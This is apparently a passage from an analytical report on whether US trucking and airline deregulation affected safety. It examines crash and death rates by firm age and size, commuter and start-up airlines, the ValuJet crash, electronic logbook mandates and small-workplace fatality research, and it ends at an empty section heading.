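The dissertation does not directly contradict Traynor and McCarthy. Accidents can fall overall while becoming more closely linked to firms' finances, if healthy firms improve faster than weak ones. But the dissertation suggests that averages can hide a group of firms in which competition made financial trouble more dangerous. A regulator would want to find those firms even if the national accident rate were falling.

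### Did competition push drivers too hard?

One of the critics' fears about established carriers concerned drivers' pay. Alexander explains that before 1980, carriers set rates through bureaus that acted as cartels, while the Commission kept new competitors out. Carriers earned more than they could have in a competitive market and shared the surplus with unionised workers. Free entry removed the surplus, and wages fell. A driver who earns less per load can make up for it by driving longer or faster.

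Federal rules made it easy for drivers to work long hours. Congress exempted employers of interstate truck drivers from paying overtime, so carriers pay no premium for a long week. Before 2004, according to the National Academies, drivers could extend their working day by recording breaks and waiting time as off-duty. They could also easily falsify paper logbooks, and most carriers did not have to install electronic ones until 2017. IIHS cites surveys indicating that many drivers work longer than the rules allow.

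Alexander gives reasons to doubt that competition would make carriers neglect safety. A carrier's future profits depend on delivering goods safely and on time, so a carrier that skimps on brakes today may lose customers later. He also argues that falling wages could lead firms to spend more on safety. Drivers accept lower pay more readily if the job is less dangerous, so a firm can offer better training and equipment in place of higher wages. If labour becomes cheaper, the firm may also hire more drivers, many of them inexperienced, and have more reason to train them.

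This argument seems most plausible for a large employer whose drivers can judge its equipment and find work elsewhere. It is weaker for an owner-operator, who has no employer to compensate him for danger and must buy new tyres out of the income that has just fallen. It also assumes that the firm will survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation, so it applies much less to a carrier that may close within months.

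The National Academies agree that deregulation made the industry highly competitive and cost-conscious and that this affected drivers' pay. Simply comparing firms would not establish whether lower pay caused more crashes. A carrier that pays well can choose drivers with long, clean records, so it would have fewer crashes even if pay had no effect on how anyone drove. A better test is to follow the same drivers as their pay changes, which can't be done with national crash rates.

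### Do small fleets crash more often?

Separate crash rates for one-truck carriers and carriers with hundreds of trucks would help, but they are hard to calculate, mostly because of the mileage. The national series uses government estimates of total truck travel, which cannot be divided among individual firms. Rates by fleet size have to rely on the mileage carriers report when they register, and carriers need to update their registrations only every two years. FMCSA filters out entries that look wrong, but the filter will miss plausible numbers that are out of date.

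Suppose small carriers drive 10 billion miles in a year and have 200 fatal crashes, or 2.0 per 100 million miles, while large carriers have 1.6 per 100 million. The small carriers' rate is then 25 percent higher. If they report only 8 billion of their miles, their rate appears to be 2.5, which is 56 percent higher. If they report 12.5 billion, the difference disappears. These errors do not cancel out in a large sample if small firms, which have no office staff to keep the forms current, tend to err in the same direction.

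Counting crashes per truck avoids the mileage problem but can make long-distance carriers look too dangerous. The average large truck drives about 23,000 miles a year, whereas a long-haul truck may drive 100,000, so a careful long-distance carrier could have more crashes per truck than a careless local one. A regulator also can't learn much from the fatal crashes of a single small firm, because they are so rare. At NHTSA's 2022 rate of 1.77 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million truck miles, a truck that drives 100,000 miles a year would be in a fatal crash about once in 565 years, so almost every one-truck carrier, even a dangerous one, has no fatal crashes on its record.

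The crash counts are also incomplete, because FMCSA's file of crashes by carrier relies on state reports, and some states leave out crashes they should include. Leasing makes it harder still to compare small and large carriers. When an owner-operator works under a larger carrier's authority, his crashes generally go on that carrier's record, so some of the risk from very small businesses is attributed to large fleets.

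Even a big difference in crash rates between small and large fleets would be hard to see in the national figures. Carriers with a single vehicle ran about 8 percent of all vehicles in 2023. If they had twice as many fatal crashes per vehicle as everyone else, the national rate would be about 8 percent higher than if their rate were the same. The actual national rate changed by about that much between 2022 and 2023.

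## Did flying become less safe when commuter and start-up airlines took over routes?

US air travel became safer overall after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Passengers in towns where a commuter airline replaced jet service probably faced more risk per flight for some years, and start-up jet airlines had worse safety records than established ones. Neither commuter nor start-up airlines flew enough to reverse the national improvement. Researchers can test this more directly for airlines than for trucking firms, because scheduled airlines report their departures to the government.

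### Established airlines

Critics worried that the established airlines, which already flew interstate routes with the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval, would skimp on safety and expand too fast into unfamiliar places. Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, summarised research with John Strong and Kurt Zorn that compared 1970–78 with 1979–85. Passenger deaths on these airlines fell from 0.42 to 0.30 per million boardings, and fatal accidents fell from 0.46 to 0.22 per million departures. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, counted all accidents on large jet airlines, including non-fatal ones, and found the rate was 36 percent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78.

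Flying had already been getting safer for decades, so Savage (1999) applied a stricter test in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, fitting a trend to the years 1960–78 and extending it to the mid-1990s. Passenger deaths per mile stayed close to the trend until five very deadly crashes in 1994–96, but accidents per departure levelled off around 1980 and ended up well above the trend.

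Savage thinks it would be hard to justify blaming deregulation for this. Jet aircraft and better air traffic control had produced most of the earlier gains, and neither changed much afterwards. In 1996 the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the main aircraft in the domestic fleet. His explanation is plausible, but it means the case for established airlines rests partly on a judgement about how much technology would have improved safety under the old system.

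### Which commuter airlines replaced the jets

Before 1978, the Board made airlines keep flying unprofitable routes to small towns. Once airlines could drop those routes, commuter airlines took over much of the service. Commuter airlines fly scheduled routes with small aircraft, defined at the time as those with 30 seats or fewer. In 1980, the head of the FAA told the commuter industry that its safety record was "unacceptable".

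Commuter airlines look less safe compared with jets when deaths are counted per mile rather than per flight. Deaths per passenger mile was the usual measure in the late 1970s, but Oster points out that the average jet flight was six times as long as the average commuter flight. Most accidents happen near the ground, and cruising accounts for only 6 percent of accidents even though it takes up 57 percent of flight time. If a passenger has the same one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 150-mile commuter flight as on a 900-mile jet flight, the commuter flight appears six times as dangerous per mile.

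Counting deaths per departure is misleading in the opposite direction. If a 15-seat plane and a 150-seat jet crash equally often and everyone on board dies, the jet has ten times as many deaths per departure, even though passengers on both face the same risk. Counting deaths per boarding avoids both problems because it measures a passenger's chance of dying on one flight. Savage compared the two parts of the industry on four measures for 1992–96, when commuter airlines' safety had already improved considerably.

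| Measure, 1992–96 | Large airlines | Commuters | Commuters ÷ large airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 2.98 | 4.41 | 1.5 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger miles | 0.27 | 1.56 | 5.8 |

Commuter airlines also differed greatly from one another. Oster ranked them by size and calculated deaths per million boardings for each group.

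| Airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest commuters | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Commuters ranked 21–50 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All smaller commuters | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| All commuters | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

In 1979–85, a passenger who switched from an established airline to one of the 20 largest commuters faced about 2.2 times the risk of dying per boarding. On a commuter outside the top 50, the risk was nearly 14 times that on an established airline. The effect on safety therefore depended on which commuters took over the abandoned routes. Oster reports that the top 20 provided most of the replacement service, but the average risk also depends on how large that majority was. If the top 20 had carried all of these passengers, the average would have been 0.67 deaths per million boardings. If they had carried nine-tenths and commuters outside the top 50 had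 carried the rest, it would have been 1.01.

Passengers also made fewer landings per trip on commuter airlines. Jets serving small towns often stopped on the way, and according to figures from Oster, Strong and Zorn that Savage cites, the switch to commuters cut the average number of intermediate stops per trip from 0.59 to 0.30. A trip by jet thus involved about 22 percent more take-offs and landings. Allowing for this narrows the safety gap between the top 20 commuter airlines and the established airlines to about 1.8 times.

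Oster concludes that the replacement commuter airlines had a safety record similar to that of the airlines they replaced. Moses and Savage saw evidence of a real increase in risk for these passengers, and the figures for 1979–85 fit their view better. The gap had probably closed by 1986–88, since the top 20's rate had fallen below the established airlines' rate of a few years earlier. However, one crash could change a three-year figure a lot.

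Savage estimated that the switch from jets to commuter airlines caused between 5 and 8 extra deaths a year from 1980 to 1996. He used the average death rate for all commuter airlines, which is probably too high if the biggest and safest ones replaced most of the jet service. Using the rate for the top 20 instead would cut his estimate for the early 1980s from about 8 deaths a year to about 4.

Any increase in deaths from commuter substitution was small compared with the likely drop in road deaths. Savage and a colleague estimated that cheaper fares and more frequent flights reduced car travel by 2.2 percent, which prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988. The estimate depends heavily on a model of how many people would otherwise have driven. Still, driving was so much more dangerous per mile that even a modest shift to flying would have prevented more deaths than commuter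 substitution caused.

### Start-up airlines

Deregulation also let new companies fly jets between states. In 1979–85 these airlines had 1.12 passenger deaths per million boardings, nearly four times the established airlines' rate. But Oster considers the numbers too small to judge. He lists only three fatal accidents among start-ups and the older charter and single-state airlines that entered interstate service. Another study that Savage describes compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85. It could not show that the new ones were less safe, and there was weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance.

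GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) examined a later group, 79 scheduled airlines that were in their first five years of operation at some point between 1990 and 1994. It compared them with 183 older airlines on accidents, incidents and enforcement actions. An accident is an event in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or the aircraft takes substantial damage. Incidents are less serious events, such as engine malfunctions. Enforcement actions range from a warning letter to the loss of an airline's certificate. "Large" airlines here are those with aircraft of more than 30 seats or an equivalent cargo capacity.

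| Airlines, 1990–94 | Departures (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 departures | Incidents per 100,000 | Enforcement actions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New large | 0.30 | 4 | 1.35 | 11.5 | 64.3 |
| Established large | 33.54 | 102 | 0.30 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| New commuter | 1.87 | 9 | 0.48 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Established commuter | 16.94 | 78 | 0.46 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| All new | 2.16 | 13 | 0.60 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
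| All established | 50.48 | 180 | 0.36 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

New airlines had an accident rate two-thirds higher than that of established airlines, but 69 of the 79 new airlines had no accidents. The Department of Transportation objected that new airlines made too few flights for a fair comparison. GAO replied that it had counted every event rather than a sample. The full count establishes the rates for those five years, but the objection still has merit because luck affects even a complete count of rare events.

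The mix of flights explains about a third of the gap in accident rates between new and established airlines. Commuter flights made up 86 percent of new airlines' departures but only 34 percent of established airlines', and among established airlines, commuters had a higher accident rate than large airlines. If new airlines had matched established airlines' rates within each class, they would have had about 9.5 accidents. They had 13, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in six.

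Almost all of the excess accidents involved large aircraft. New commuter airlines had nine accidents when about 8.6 would be expected, so they barely differed from older commuter airlines. New airlines flying large aircraft had four when about 0.9 would be expected. Chance would produce four or more in only about one in 75 such periods, though three airlines accounted for all four. New airlines flew 4 percent of departures, so even if their record reflected their true risk, they raised the combined accident rate by less than 3 percent.

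Incidents are more common than accidents, so they give a firmer basis for comparison. Their rate was 52 percent higher at new airlines than at established ones, and more than twice as high at new large airlines. Savage found a similar difference for 1991–95, when new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures and established ones had 5.1. However, pilots at the new jet airlines deviated from the rules or instructions less often.

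New commuter airlines had 5.6 incidents per 100,000 departures in their first year, about the same as established commuters. The rate rose to 11.6 in the third year and fell to 4.8 in the fifth. If inexperience were the whole explanation, the first year should have been the worst. FAA officials suggested to GAO that fleets had grown faster than airlines could train staff and organise maintenance. The later drop suggests that airlines become safer as they mature, but part of the drop may have come from weak airlines closing before their fifth year.

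Enforcement actions are harder to interpret because the FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often as established ones. The new airlines had eight times as many actions per departure, but about 2.6 times as many per inspection. Ten of the 29 new large airlines received three-quarters of the actions against that group.

The FAA did not direct its inspections at the airlines that most needed them. Its national guidelines did not distinguish between new and established airlines, and local offices decided where to do more inspections. Seventeen of the new large airlines had most of that group's incidents and enforcement actions. The FAA inspected one of these 17 once every two departures and another once every 66. Of the 17 new commuter airlines that it inspected less than average, eight had above-average rates of incidents or enforcement actions, while it inspected one airline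 with a clean record once every two departures. Officials said that some troubled airlines may have received few inspections because they flew to airports far from their inspectors' offices.

### Air taxis

Air taxis fly on request rather than to a public timetable. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) found that between January 1990 and July 1991 they had about 13 times as many accidents per flight hour as large airlines and 5 times as many as commuters. Measuring accidents per hour makes short flights look more dangerous, because each hour includes more take-offs and landings. In 2011 commuters had 2.3 times the large airlines' accident rate per departure but 8 times their rate per hour, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero*. The gap between air taxis and large airlines would probably also be smaller per departure, but it is so large that it is unlikely to disappear.

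In fiscal year 1990, 27 percent of air taxis did not receive inspections that the FAA was required to perform. On routine visits, inspectors generally missed the violations that later led the FAA to issue emergency revocations of operators' certificates. Special inspections, which were more thorough, worked better. GAO reported that the FAA had given air taxis lower priority than large airlines and commuter airlines and had not carried out an industry-wide special inspection since 1985.

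From 1990 to 1994, about twice as many people died in air taxi accidents as in commuter airline accidents, although air taxis were a lower priority for inspection. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists 302 air taxi deaths in *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data* and 153 commuter deaths in *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*. A regulator with too few inspectors might reasonably start with the firms that carry the most passengers, but these figures make it questionable to rank commuters above air taxis.

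### The commuter rules of 1978 and 1995

The FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978. It had begun the revision in the early 1970s for reasons unrelated to deregulation. The new rules raised standards for maintenance, crew training and pilots' qualifications, and required more equipment to be working before take-off. Commuter airlines' accident rate then fell from 2.14 per 100,000 departures in 1980 to 0.70 in 1985 and 0.31 in 1996, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

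Commuter airlines were changing their aircraft at the same time. Savage attributes most of the improvement in safety to growing traffic, which led these airlines to buy larger planes with turboprop engines. Piston engines powered about three-quarters of the commuter fleet in 1978 and about a quarter in 1994. The share of commuter passenger miles flown on aircraft with fewer than 20 seats fell from 80 percent to 21 percent.

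The differences between large and small commuter airlines suggest that the rules mattered too. Oster notes that the 20 largest already did what the new rules required, and their death rate hardly changed between 1970–78 and 1979–85. The rate for airlines outside the top 50, which had the most to change, fell by 69 percent, even though the FAA had cut its inspectors in the early 1980s. Better aircraft reached the larger commuter airlines in the mid to late 1980s. The top 20's death rate then fell by 82 percent, while the smallest group's rate rose slightly. This roughly fits the idea that the rules helped the weakest firms first and technology helped the strongest later. However, the airlines in each group changed over time, and firms that closed may account for some of the early gain.

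In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, argued that the rules for commuter airlines were still too weak. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) said that commuters still had twice the accident rate of large airlines and that 56 people had died in 14 fatal commuter accidents over 26 months. Some of the differences in how commuters and large airlines operated came from the rules. A large airline could not start a scheduled passenger flight without a licensed dispatcher's authorisation. Commuter pilots had no such backup, and some described checking the fuel and the plane's weight and balance themselves while baggage and passengers were coming aboard, with 15 minutes or less between flights. The NTSB also acknowledged causes that airlines could not easily change, such as bad weather at lower altitudes and airports with poorer landing aids.

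The FAA responded in 1995 with a rule that applied large-airline standards to scheduled flights on aircraft with 10 or more seats. Most of the change took effect in March 1997. Savage calculated that more than 98 percent of commuter flying would then come under the stricter standards.

It is nearly impossible to judge the rule from the published commuter accident rates, because the larger operators moved into the large-airline category and left the smallest aircraft behind. Between 1996 and 1998, the number of commuter accidents fell from 11 to 8. The accident rate still rose from 0.31 to 1.13 per 100,000 departures, because annual departures fell from 3.5 million to 0.7 million, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

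Commuters that flew larger aircraft and already followed large-airline rules in 1991–95 offer a somewhat better clue. According to Savage, they had 2.4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, less than half the established jet airlines' rate. They were also among the biggest commuters, so their size and aircraft may explain their good record as much as the rules do. But their record shows that regional airlines could operate at least as safely as the airlines they fed passengers to.

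### ValuJet and Colgan

ValuJet started flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. It relied heavily on outside firms for maintenance. In October 1994 FAA inspectors found 35 violations. The airline had flown one plane with broken cargo door locks and another more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line. It was fined $8,500 for these two violations. GAO found that through 1994 ValuJet's incident rate was 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, but that the FAA inspected it about a third as often.

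Another detailed inspection of ValuJet in September 1995 found 58 violations, and a special review the next spring produced 130 findings. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet jet caught fire in flight and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent oxygen generators as cargo without packing or labelling them safely. The NTSB blamed the contractor, ValuJet's supervision of it and the FAA's failure to require fire protection in that type of cargo hold. ValuJet agreed to suspend its flights in June.

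The FAA noticed ValuJet's problems well before the crash, so more inspections alone might not have prevented it. The agency also had to act on what inspectors found and hold the airline responsible for its contractors. An internal review after the crash recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years. GAO later reported that a national FAA team had begun helping local offices review new airlines in their first year. The wider reform was slower, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2005) found that the FAA's newer inspection system, which looks for weaknesses in how an airline manages safety, covered 16 airlines. Another 99 passenger airlines, which had carried about 200 million people in 2004, were inspected under other procedures.

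A similar problem arose with regional flights in February 2009, when a plane that Colgan Air flew under Continental's brand stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Colgan already operated under large-airline rules, but the captain had responded wrongly to the stall warning. A 2010 law required airline co-pilots to hold the same class of licence as captains, which generally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Both Colgan pilots had more hours than that, so the requirement would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. The law also made ticket sellers tell customers which airline would operate each flight. Fatal airline crashes are too rare for anyone to tell from the record since 2009 how much the law helped.

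The deadliest regional accident since then is weak evidence about the safety of small airlines. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines collided near Washington, DC, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the design of the surrounding airspace as an "intolerable risk".

### The latest rates

No one died aboard a scheduled flight by a major US airline in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. Worldwide, airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights.

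Recent rates for small US operators are harder to find. Scheduled commuter airlines, which now mostly fly aircraft with fewer than 10 seats, had 0.71 accidents per 100,000 departures in 2011, compared with 0.31 for large airlines. For air taxis, the accident and flight-hour counts in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. On-Demand Air Taxi Safety Data* (2012) imply 4.7 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 1980, 6.1 in 1985, 4.8 in 1990 and 1.5 by 2008. Air taxis became much safer, but mostly after the first decade of deregulation.

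The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) covers the roughly 1,850 operators that still fly under the small-aircraft rules, both scheduled and on demand. They had 576 accidents between 2010 and 2022, 116 of them fatal, and their accident rates remained higher than the large airlines'. Some do unusually dangerous work, such as flying patients at night or carrying mail to remote parts of Alaska, so firm size doesn't explain the whole difference.

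About 550 of these operators rely on a single pilot or a single captain. They face the lightest rules and oversight. In 2024 the FAA required all small operators to adopt formal safety management systems, but it exempted this group from the parts it considered impractical. The NTSB could not determine whether they crash more often than the others, because neither its accident records nor the FAA's estimates of flying time separate operators in enough detail.

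## Do new and small firms break safety rules more often, and why?

New trucking firms break some safety rules more often than established ones, but the gap is smaller than in the most striking figures, and the gap in crashes is smaller still. Size has a less consistent effect. Outside transport, workers are most likely to die at small sites, but the smallest companies are among the safest employers at those sites.

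### The safety learning curve

Corsi and Fanara (1988) named the idea that new carriers become safer as they gain experience. They used federal inspectors' reviews of for-hire carriers from September 1986 to April 1988, and grouped the carriers by when the Interstate Commerce Commission first certified them. The Volpe Center, the Department of Transportation's research centre, reports their results in *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000).

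| | Certified before July 1980 | July 1980 to 1984 | 1985 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Had an effective system to control drivers' hours | 37.0% | 35.0% | 16.8% |
| Followed vehicle inspection procedures | 40.7% | 46.8% | 29.3% |
| Had a driver safety training programme | 33.7% | 32.0% | 17.4% |

The newest carriers had 47 percent more crashes per mile than the oldest and were about half as likely to control hours or train drivers. The middle group, with roughly three to six years' experience, nearly matched the oldest on hours and training and did better on vehicle inspections, so if carriers learn to comply, they learn fast. The middle group had also entered under the easier test of the 1980 Act, so stricter screening before 1980 probably doesn't explain the older firms' better compliance.

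As with the new commuter airlines, closures of weak firms could produce such a curve even if no firm learns anything. Suppose 80 careful firms each commit one violation a year and 20 careless firms each commit five, for an average of 1.8 per firm. If half the careless firms then close, the average falls to 1.44, even though the surviving firms behave as they did before.

### Three federal attempts to repeat the result

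The Volpe Center first tried to repeat the finding in 1995, with Corsi's help. It found no relationship between a carrier's age and its chance of a satisfactory rating. Crash rates did fall with age, but the analysts later discovered that they had counted only preventable crashes and that the official definition of a crash had changed partway through.

The second attempt, the Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), used 23,575 reviews from 1993 to 1997. Carriers between one and three years old had 0.76 crashes per million miles, 11 percent more than carriers over ten years old. But carriers five to six years old had the highest rate, and the analysts concluded that the pattern was too uneven to be a learning curve. They had to exclude first-year carriers, where a learning curve should be steepest, because the reviews compared a full year's estimated mileage with only part of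 a year's crashes. In a separate test of crashes per truck in 1996, the newest for-hire carriers had about 20 percent more than the oldest, but among all carriers the newest had slightly fewer.

The gap between new and older carriers may be larger than it appeared, because the carriers' ages were unreliable. The analysts dated each carrier from its federal registration, but when they surveyed 571 newly registered carriers, they found that those working between states had started operating about three years before registering, on average. Just over half of the private carriers, which haul their own goods, had been running trucks for more than five years. Many of them thought of themselves as builders or shopkeepers, not as motor carriers. Some firms evidently break a registration rule because they don't realise they are in a regulated industry.

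The same study reports "clear evidence" of a learning curve in compliance, based on 23,016 reviews. It measured violations per 1,000 drivers, but first-year carriers averaged four drivers each and carriers over ten years old averaged 70, so this measure mixes age with size. Dividing the study's counts by the number of reviews gives very different results.

| Violations found | First-year carriers | Carriers over 10 years old | New ÷ old |
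|---|---|---|---|
| Acute management violations per 1,000 drivers | 128.8 | 3.3 | 39 |
| Acute management violations per 100 reviews | 52 | 23 | 2.3 |
| Critical management patterns per 1,000 drivers | 206.3 | 9.7 | 21 |
| Critical management patterns per 100 reviews | 84 | 68 | 1.2 |
| Acute driver violations per 1,000 drivers | 10.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Acute driver violations per 100 reviews | 4 | 15 | 0.3 |

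An acute violation is one so serious that a single case suggests the firm has no effective safety management. A critical violation counts only as a pattern, when the firm breaks the rule on at least a tenth of the occasions when it could. One such pattern works out to 250 per 1,000 drivers at a four-driver firm but only 14 at a 70-driver firm. The count per review is therefore fairer for management duties, which a firm mostly meets or fails as a whole, and by that count new carriers do worse by a much smaller margin than by the count per driver. The count per driver is fairer for driver violations, since a firm with more drivers has more chances to break the rules. Neither count separates the effect of age from that of size, which would require comparing old and new firms with the same number of drivers.

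The third attempt, Wright's *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat* (2000), did find a link between a carrier's age and crashes. It used the scores that the government used to choose carriers for inspection, and counted a carrier as new for its first two years after registration. Of the carriers with an accident score, 47.7 percent of the new ones and 23.7 percent of the experienced ones were in the range that the system treats as deficient.

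This doubling is less informative than it looks, because a carrier needed at least two crashes to get an accident score. Two crashes in two years give a two-truck firm a rate of 0.5 per truck per year, but a 50-truck firm only 0.02. Most new carriers had one or two trucks, so any that got a score were almost certain to get a bad one. The comparison also left out the many new carriers with no crashes.

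Wright's roadside inspection results are more convincing because they adjust for the number of inspections. Among new carriers, 51.8 percent had deficient scores for violations that take a driver off the road, compared with 24.7 percent of experienced carriers. The gap was much narrower for vehicle defects, at 34.0 percent versus 27.1 percent.

Other studies also disagree about whether new carriers have more accidents. According to the literature review in *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics* (Dammen, 2005), Corsi and Fanara reported in 1989 that new carriers had accident rates 27 to 33 percent higher than established ones. Moses and Savage found in 1994 that larger firms had fewer crashes but that a firm's age made no apparent difference.

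### Why new and small firms might comply less

The simplest explanation is that compliance can cost small firms more per mile. If a compliance system costs $10,000 a year whatever the size of the fleet, it adds 10 cents a mile for a firm with one truck driving 100,000 miles a year, but a tenth of a cent for a firm with 100 such trucks. Small firms would then break rules more often whether they were new or old, especially rules that cost the same to follow however many trucks a firm has.

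Small firms also have fewer safety specialists. RAND's *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006) cites a survey from the early 1980s in which 2 percent of workplaces with 8 to 99 workers employed safety or industrial hygiene staff, compared with 59 percent of those with 500 or more. *Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size* (1988) found that larger firms were more likely to fix hazards, and its results supported both internal differences between firms and differences in outside incentives as explanations. Insurance is one such incentive. RAND notes that insurers adjust a large firm's premiums to its injury claims but charge a small firm roughly the average for its trade, so a small firm saves little on premiums by preventing an injury.

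Studies disagree about whether firms that are short of money neglect safety, as critics of deregulation feared. Dammen describes a 1992 study by Beard that found profitable carriers did better at roadside inspections. Another study, by Chow, found little connection between a carrier's finances and its safety activities, though carriers replaced equipment more often as their finances improved. If lack of money were the main problem for new carriers, worn brakes and tyres should be among the first signs. Wright's results show a much bigger gap for drivers than for vehicles, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although a new firm may start with decent trucks.

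His results for foreign carriers suggest that unfamiliarity with the rules matters. Canadian firms that newly registered in the US were usually experienced truckers at home but new to American rules and inspectors. Of these firms, 50.3 percent had deficient driver scores, compared with 35.0 percent of Canadian carriers registered for longer. Vehicles were excellent in both groups. Mexican carriers showed a similar gap for drivers and none for vehicles.

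Training should help if firms break rules because they don't know them. FMCSA ran a training and testing programme for new carriers and reported fewer failed safety audits, roadside violations and crashes among those that completed it. But firms that finish a course may be more conscientious to begin with, and only randomly assigning the training would rule that out.

Finally, some owners may never have intended to comply. They would break rules from the first day, and training would do little for them. At the time of the 1998 study, they would have faced few barriers to entry, since a carrier could start interstate work by registering and buying insurance, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *New Entrant Safety Research*. Such owners could also produce the false learning curve described earlier if their firms close sooner than others.

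Researchers could separate these explanations by following every new firm from its first year, including those that later close. If individual firms' violation rates fall while their size stays the same, the firms are probably learning. If the average rate falls only because firms with high rates leave, selection is the better explanation. If a firm's violations fall when it grows large enough to hire a safety manager, the problem was its small size. If its violations rise when its profits fall, the problem was a lack of money.

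Recent data from the regulator don't settle whether firms are less safe when they are new. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*, firms that entered in 2018 were involved in 1.3 percent of large truck and bus crashes that year and about 3.5 percent by 2021. These are shares of all crashes, not crashes per mile. Most of the entrants operated for only part of 2018, and the survivors may have added trucks later, so their share could rise even as each driver became safer.

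### Better logs, worse driving

The Department of Transportation predicted that its requirement for electronic logbooks, which took effect on December 18, 2017, would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined the requirement's actual effects.

The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* summarises a study of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. Eight of these carriers served as a control group for the smaller ones, most of which had to change their practices. Carriers with one truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the rules on drivers' hours after the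 mandate, but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have increased. Even after the improvement, small carriers broke the hours rules more often than the large carriers in the control group.

Scott and his colleagues explain this with offence displacement, the idea from criminology that people who can no longer commit one offence switch to another. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so one who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles per hour would have to average about 65 to earn the same in 11 hours. The device records the shorter day but doesn't prevent speeding.

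Whether the exchange makes roads safer depends on how many crashes each behaviour causes. Suppose that excess hours cause a share *a* of small carriers' crashes and unsafe driving causes a share *b*, and that each kind of crash changes in proportion to the violations:

change in crashes = 0.26*b* − 0.43*a*

Crashes rise if *b* is more than about 1.65 times *a*. For example, if long hours caused 10 percent of crashes and unsafe driving caused 30 percent, total crashes would rise by 3.5 percent. The 10 and 30 percent shares are invented, but the university's summary describes fatigue as having a fairly limited link to fatal truck crashes and unsafe driving as having a much stronger one.

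The increase in unsafe driving could have another cause, because eight very large carriers are an imperfect guide to what one-truck firms would have done without the mandate. For example, if a busy freight market in 2018 gave small carriers more reason to hurry, the effect would have looked much like displacement. The result for crashes is less ambiguous, because the department expected a clear fall and none appeared among the firms most affected.

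Even before the mandate, it was unclear how well compliance with the hours rules predicted crashes. Dammen cites a 1984 study in which carriers that broke these rules more had fewer accidents, while carriers that broke other safety rules more had more accidents. Ten years later, Moses and Savage found that carriers with better hours compliance were safer. A regulator that counts only violations of an easily monitored rule may therefore record progress when harm has stayed the same. A rule that a person must approve each decision an AI system makes could have this effect if employees approve decisions without reading them.

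### Small sites and small companies

RAND's study distinguished small workplaces from small companies, since a ten-person depot may be a whole business or part of a 300-person company. The study covered 17,481 deaths that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, investigated between 1992 and 2001. OSHA generally doesn't investigate highway crashes or assaults, so the results are mostly about hazards other than driving.

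In every major sector examined except retail, sites with fewer than 20 workers had between 4 and 10 times the death rate of the safest site size. Comparing companies by their total workforce gave a similar but weaker pattern. But when RAND compared sites of the same size, larger companies were not consistently safer. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that small sites run by companies with 20 to 999 employees had two to five times the death rate of similar sites run by smaller or larger companies.

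This counts against the explanations based on cost and specialist staff, which predict that the smallest companies are the most dangerous. RAND tentatively suggests that the owner of a very small company is usually on site and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would. A mid-sized company may have too many sites for its owner to watch and too few workers to justify a safety specialist at each. If something similar happens with AI, a branch office using a tool that nobody at headquarters checks could be riskier than a sole trader who reads every output.

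Breaking rules seems to account for some of the danger at small sites. The share of deaths in which OSHA cited a serious violation was at least as high there as at large sites, so the rate of deaths linked to violations was also much higher. But companies may put their most dangerous work at small sites, in which case size itself would cause less of the harm. Comparisons between industries have the same weakness. *Small Businesses with High Fatality Rates* reports that death rates are frequently higher in industries dominated by small workplaces. It counts mining among the industries with small businesses, and a small quarry may be dangerous because of the work rather than its size.

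RAND (2006) suggested that single-site small firms might deserve lighter regulation and that OSHA should focus more on mid-sized firms with small sites. It also noted that a site's total risk depends on how many people work there. If workers at an eight-person site faced five times the usual risk, an inspection that cut risk by the same proportion everywhere would prevent no more harm there than at a 40-person site with the usual risk.

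### Clean small firms and large offenders

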